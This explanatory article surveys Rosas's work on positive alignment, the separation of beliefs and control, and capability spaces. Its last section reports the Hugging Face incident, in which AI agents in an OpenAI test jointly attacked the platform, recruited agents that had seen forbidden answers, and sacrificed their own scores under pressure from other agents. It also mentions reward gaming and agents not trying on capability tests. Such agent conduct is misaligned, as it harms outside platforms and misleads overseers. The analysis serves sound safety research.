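Rosas also co-wrote *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, May 2026), a position paper on what AI safety research should aim for, with 15 others, including researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Positive Alignment* argues that most work on aligning AI with human interests tries to prevent harm, which is necessary but not enough. An AI system could obey every safety rule and still flatter its users or give them quick answers when they need to understand something. The paper argues that developers should design systems that actively help people to live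 well.

They compare the field today to psychology before researchers began to study well-being as well as mental illness. They also borrow the idea of an attractor from dynamical systems, where it means a pattern of behaviour that a system tends to settle into. Safety training pushes a model away from bad attractors but gives it no good one to move towards. They suggest that a good attractor might prevent faults such as flattery without developers having to correct each one separately. This hypothesis is supported mainly by the analogy with psychology.

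Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, in which AI companies would decide what a good life is and steer people towards it. They propose that users and communities should choose the goals themselves, with the option of a system that simply follows instructions, and that many separate bodies should oversee AI rather than one.

In issue 457 of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark finds the line of thought interesting but considers some of the paper's criticisms of mainstream safety work "a bit weak" and says they could be read as uncharitable to existing research. The paper's survey partly supports him, because it lists training on human feedback and training on written principles both as standard methods of preventing harm and as existing approaches to positive alignment.

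## What does Rosas argue about agents, beliefs and goals?

In a 2026 essay on LessWrong, Rosas argues that the division between an agent's beliefs and desires follows from mathematics. Psychologists and economists usually describe an agent as something that acts on beliefs and desires, but they take both as given. Rosas starts with a designer who asks only for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Under general conditions, one way to produce that behaviour is to have one component work out what is probably true and another decide what to do about it. Rosas groups the theorems behind this result under the name "separation principle".

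### The separation principle

A separation theorem identifies a problem whose parts can be solved separately and still give the best overall solution. This doesn't usually work. Someone who picks the best job and then the best flat, for example, may end up with a terrible commute. Rosas takes as his model a theorem from Shannon's theory of communication, the field he trained in. Sending data over a noisy channel takes compression, which removes unnecessary bits, and error correction, which adds check bits. Under mild conditions, one team can design the compression without knowing anything about the channel, and another can design the error correction without knowing anything about the data. The combined system still works as well as any joint design.

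For agents, Rosas starts from a standard problem in reinforcement learning. The environment has a state that the agent can't see. Each action changes this state with certain probabilities, and the agent then receives a reward and an observation that partly reveals the new state. The designer wants the policy (the rule for choosing the next action from everything the agent has seen and done) with the highest expected value of

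r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at each step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Beliefs do not appear in the problem.

The agent's history gets longer with every step, so a policy that works directly from histories needs an answer for a huge number of them. The belief state is a shorter summary. It consists of the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would give to the hidden states after what it has observed. If b(s) is the current probability of state s, then after action a and observation o the new probability of state s′ is

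b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum predicts where the environment has moved, and the first factor gives more weight to states that make the observation likely. The symbol ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. The formula uses only the old belief, the latest action and the latest observation, so the agent can forget everything else without making its predictions worse.

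An agent always knows its own belief state. The designer can therefore treat the belief as the state, which turns the original problem into one where nothing is hidden. Solving this new problem gives an optimal policy for the original one. The policy has two parts. Inference turns observations into beliefs, and control turns beliefs into actions. The reward affects only control.

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and the agent receives independent signals that are each right 85% of the time. After one signal for the left door, the agent's belief that the prize is there is 0.85. After two, it is 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97. Opening the correct door is worth 10, opening the wrong one is worth −100, and opening neither is worth 0. At 0.85, opening the left door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average, so the agent declines. At 0.97 it is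 worth about 6.7, so the agent opens the door. If opening the wrong door is worth −20 instead, the belief after one signal is still 0.85, but opening the left door is now worth 5.5 on average, so the agent opens it.

The agent in this example also has no reason to remember which signals led to its belief. Two signals for the left door and one for the right, in any order, give a belief of 0.85, the same as a single signal for the left.

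The agent needs the probability itself, not just a best guess. The best guess is the left door at both 0.85 and 0.97, but with a penalty of 100 the agent should open it only at 0.97. A best guess is enough in a special case from control theory, in which the environment changes linearly, the noise follows a bell curve and penalties grow with the square of the error. In this case, a heating controller can estimate the room's temperature from noisy readings and then act as if the estimate were exact, because its actions don't affect the uncertainty in its estimate.

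In most problems, actions also affect what the agent learns. Rosas gives the example of a robot that takes a detour past a landmark to find out where it is. The agent at the doors might similarly give up some reward for a second signal. With a penalty of 100 and a belief of 0.85, there is a 74.5% chance that the second signal agrees with the first, which makes opening the door worth about 6.7. If the signals disagree, the belief falls back to 0.5 and the agent declines. If only one more signal is available, the agent should give up to about 5 in reward for it. Control can be used to calculate this because it involves planning over future beliefs as well as future rewards.

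### What the split explains

Rosas concludes that beliefs and desires can be properties of the best solution to a problem, rather than assumptions about how minds work. He also argues that a designer can update inference and control independently, changing only the control when the goal changes and only the inference when the environment changes.

The claim about new environments is too strong, because control also uses the environment's probabilities for planning. If the second signal at the doors were right only 60% of the time, it would raise the belief to only about 0.89, even when it agreed with the first. With a penalty of 100, the agent needs a belief of about 0.91 before opening a door is worthwhile. The agent should now give up no reward to get the signal, although its belief is still 0.85 and its goal is the same.

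Rosas acknowledges that he hasn't derived desire itself. The theorems explain why someone can treat an agent's desires separately from its beliefs, but they can't explain why the agent wants anything, because the problem includes a reward from the start. He suggests that an explanation of where desires come from might have to involve natural selection.

Even the separation between beliefs and values is less clear to someone who sees only an agent's behaviour. *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, another LessWrong post, points out that the same preferences can usually be divided into beliefs and values in several ways. For example, an agent might start with a belief of only 0.2 that the prize is behind the left door, but multiply every gain and loss by 2.5 when the prize is there and by 0.625 when it isn't. It would make the same choices as the agent above, whatever signals it received. Rosas's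 argument avoids this ambiguity because the designer specifies the true probabilities and the reward in advance, but a researcher studying a finished agent doesn't have that advantage.

The theorems also assume an agent with enough computing power to behave almost optimally. Rosas says the split can fail if the agent has limited computation or a wrong model of its environment, or if it interacts with other agents. What the agent should represent may then depend on its goals. He suggests that wishful thinking and motivated reasoning could sometimes be rational responses to limited resources.

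A commenter on the essay objected that modelling the whole environment wastes computation, and that animals mostly model what matters to them, such as food, mates and predators, and ignore the mineral content of rocks. Rosas called this "absolutely right", agreed that it would be more efficient to estimate only the features relevant to the task, and said he would write a follow-up. This is a significant concession, because the goal determines which features are relevant. An agent that saves computation this way lets its desires shape its inference, and if its goal changes, it may need information it never collected.

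### Looking for beliefs in trained networks

Rosas stresses that the separation principle is normative. It describes one way to build an optimal agent, not how any particular agent works. When another commenter asked whether the argument presupposes beliefs, Rosas answered that a policy can map histories to actions without computing beliefs, for example by using a gigantic look-up table.

He nevertheless expects researchers to find something like beliefs inside capable AI systems. He argues that any agent close to optimal must compute something as informative as the belief state, even if researchers can't easily read it. He adds that deep learning tends to find simple implementations where they exist, and that inference followed by control is much simpler than a look-up table.

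His main evidence comes from colleagues at Simplex, who looked inside transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A belief about three hidden states can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. The researchers found this kind of geometry in the residual stream, the set of numbers that a transformer passes from layer to layer. Rosas calls the finding "an early vindication" of his expectation.

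However, an agent may be able to act optimally without tracking everything a network would need to predict its observations. Suppose the agent at the doors could also see signs of tomorrow's weather, which had no effect on the prize. A network that predicted all of the agent's observations would have to track the weather, but an agent that wanted only the prize could ignore it and still choose perfectly. The full belief state is therefore enough for optimal behaviour but not always necessary, so "must" is too strong. Rosas's colleagues at XOR Labs are now studying how far the Simplex findings apply to agents trained by reinforcement learning on control tasks.

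### Capability space

In the separation essay, Rosas also borrows an idea from the biologist Michael Levin, who compares agents by how far back they can remember and how far ahead they can plan. A tick can do little of either, while people can plan decades ahead. Rosas suggests measuring these spans of memory and planning with tools from computational mechanics.

In *Utilities as Legendre duals of probabilities*, an essay from August 2026, Rosas discusses another way to compare agents, by the range of rewards each can maximise. Researchers often use this measure, but Rosas says he is "not a big fan" of rewards. They suit games, which come with scores, but real-life tasks rarely do. When designers invent their own rewards, agents tend to find ways to score well that defeat the purpose. He admits that it is hard to find an alternative that works as well.

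The essay builds on a proposal by Roy Fox, whose work Rosas came across at a reinforcement learning workshop. Each policy an agent can follow makes some courses of events more likely and others less likely. Fox defines the agent's capability space as the set of all environment behaviours that its policies can bring about, with each behaviour described by its probabilities. The definition doesn't involve rewards. One agent is more capable than another if its capability space contains the other's. Some pairs of agents can't be ranked this way. For example, if one agent can set the chance of an outcome anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7 and another anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, each can do something that the other can't.

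Fox assumes that the agent can choose freely among its policies, and that the set of policies includes its own boundary. He also assumes that an agent capable of two behaviours can produce any mixture of them, for instance by tossing a coin to choose between them. When a commenter questioned the mixing assumption, Rosas agreed that it is "not trivial at all". An agent that always responds to the same situation in the same way might be unable to randomise.

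With these assumptions, Rosas shows that test scores can describe the capability space completely. For example, the agent that can set the chance of outcome A anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7 has a best average score of 0.7 on a test that gives 1 point for getting A. On a test that gives 1 point for avoiding A, its best average score is 0.8, because it can lower the chance of A to 0.2. From these two scores alone, a tester can work out that the agent's range is 0.2 to 0.7.

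The general version uses a utility function u, which gives a score u(x) to every course of events x. If C is the capability space, the agent's best expected score is

S(u) = max Σ_x p(x) u(x), over all behaviours p in C

This is an example of the Legendre–Fenchel transform, which describes a curved shape by the straight lines that touch it instead of by its points. Each utility function sets the direction of a line, and the best score sets its position. Under Fox's assumptions, applying the transform twice gives back the original shape. The best scores on every possible test therefore contain the same information as the capability space.

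Nobody can run every possible test, though, and a limited number generally gives only an outer bound, a region that contains everything the agent can do and perhaps some things it can't. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, A, B and C. An agent can raise the chance of A to 0.5 or the chance of B to 0.5, but it can't raise their combined chance above 0.6, so C always has a chance of at least 0.4. A test that rewards only A and a test that rewards only B would each give a score of 0.5. Those two scores don't rule out the agent giving A and B a chance of 0.5 each and so preventing C entirely. A third test, which rewards either A or B, would rule this out by giving a score of only 0.6.

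Each test cuts away the part of the region on one side of a straight line. If the capability space has curved edges, no finite number of cuts can match it exactly. A finite number of well-chosen tests is enough when the space has only flat sides, for example if the environment has finitely many states and the tester knows the probabilities of moving between them.

Rosas thinks this could help with AI safety, where a developer often wants to know what an agent could do, not just what it does. An outer bound helps because the agent can't produce any dangerous outcome that the bound excludes. But the bound is reliable only if the agent does its best in every test. If the first agent scored 0.5 on "get A" because it didn't try, the tester would wrongly conclude that it couldn't reach 0.7, and the mathematics gives no way to detect the mistake.

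The separation principle leaves open what an agent desires, and the duality does not settle the question. Utility functions emerge from the duality without being assumed, but Rosas notes that they lack their usual meaning. "Get A" and "avoid A" both help to describe the same agent, and neither shows which outcome the agent would choose.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test worked together to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and some risked their own chance of success to help the group, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Reinforcement learning is supposed to strengthen behaviour that earns reward, so it is hard to see why an agent would give up its own score. Rosas discussed this in a LessWrong post, "On the origins of altruistic behaviour in the Hugging Face incident".

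In his comments, Rosas discusses two possible explanations. The agents may have misgeneralised, carrying over habits from training to a situation where those habits no longer earned reward, or they may have cared more about the group completing its goal than about their own scores. He says it would be good to test both explanations with further analyses. He also remarks that "misgeneralisation" may be the wrong word if the agents were never aiming at reward. That possibility matters for his separation essay too, because the reward a developer uses in training may not be what the finished agent wants.

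*Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, a post by another LessWrong user, suggests how training could have produced the behaviour. If five agents each receive the group's total score, an agent gains one point overall when it gives up a point so that two others can gain one each. After such training, it might keep making these sacrifices in a test where scores aren't shared. The post cites OpenAI's confirmation that it trains agents to work together, but the shared reward is the post's own inference.

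A commenter on the post proposed that the agents had instead learned to follow instructions from their surroundings, including messages from other agents. If so, an agent's sacrifices should depend on how hard other agents pressed it, whereas if shared rewards were responsible, they should depend on how much it expected the group to benefit. The commenter found examples of both patterns in a report on the incident by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations.

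Some users looked for an explanation based on self-interest. *Self sacrifice in an AI agent swarm is individually rational* compares the agents' behaviour to a lottery that each would have been glad to enter. Each agent has a small chance of having to sacrifice itself and a large chance of benefiting from another's sacrifice, so it gains on average by committing in advance. But the author backed away from this explanation after a commenter argued that common forms of reinforcement learning produce agents that consider only what their own actions cause. Such an agent would have no reason to go through with the sacrifice once it had lost the lottery.

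Some of the agents that made sacrifices may have had little to lose. Axios reports that the group recruited agents that had already seen forbidden answers or were nearing the end of their runs, and that one of them judged its own utility to be "already near zero". The commenter who proposed the instruction-following account describes another agent that still had a score to lose and called off its experiment after weighing the benefit to the group against its own risk.

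If an agent did give up a real chance of success, researchers couldn't tell from its actions alone whether it had an unusual desire or a mistaken belief. An agent that wanted the group to succeed would behave the same way as one that wanted only its own points but wrongly believed that everyone shared a score. Researchers could try to tell these apart by repeating the test and telling the agents clearly that each will receive only its own score. An agent with the mistaken belief should then stop making sacrifices, while one that cares about the group should continue.
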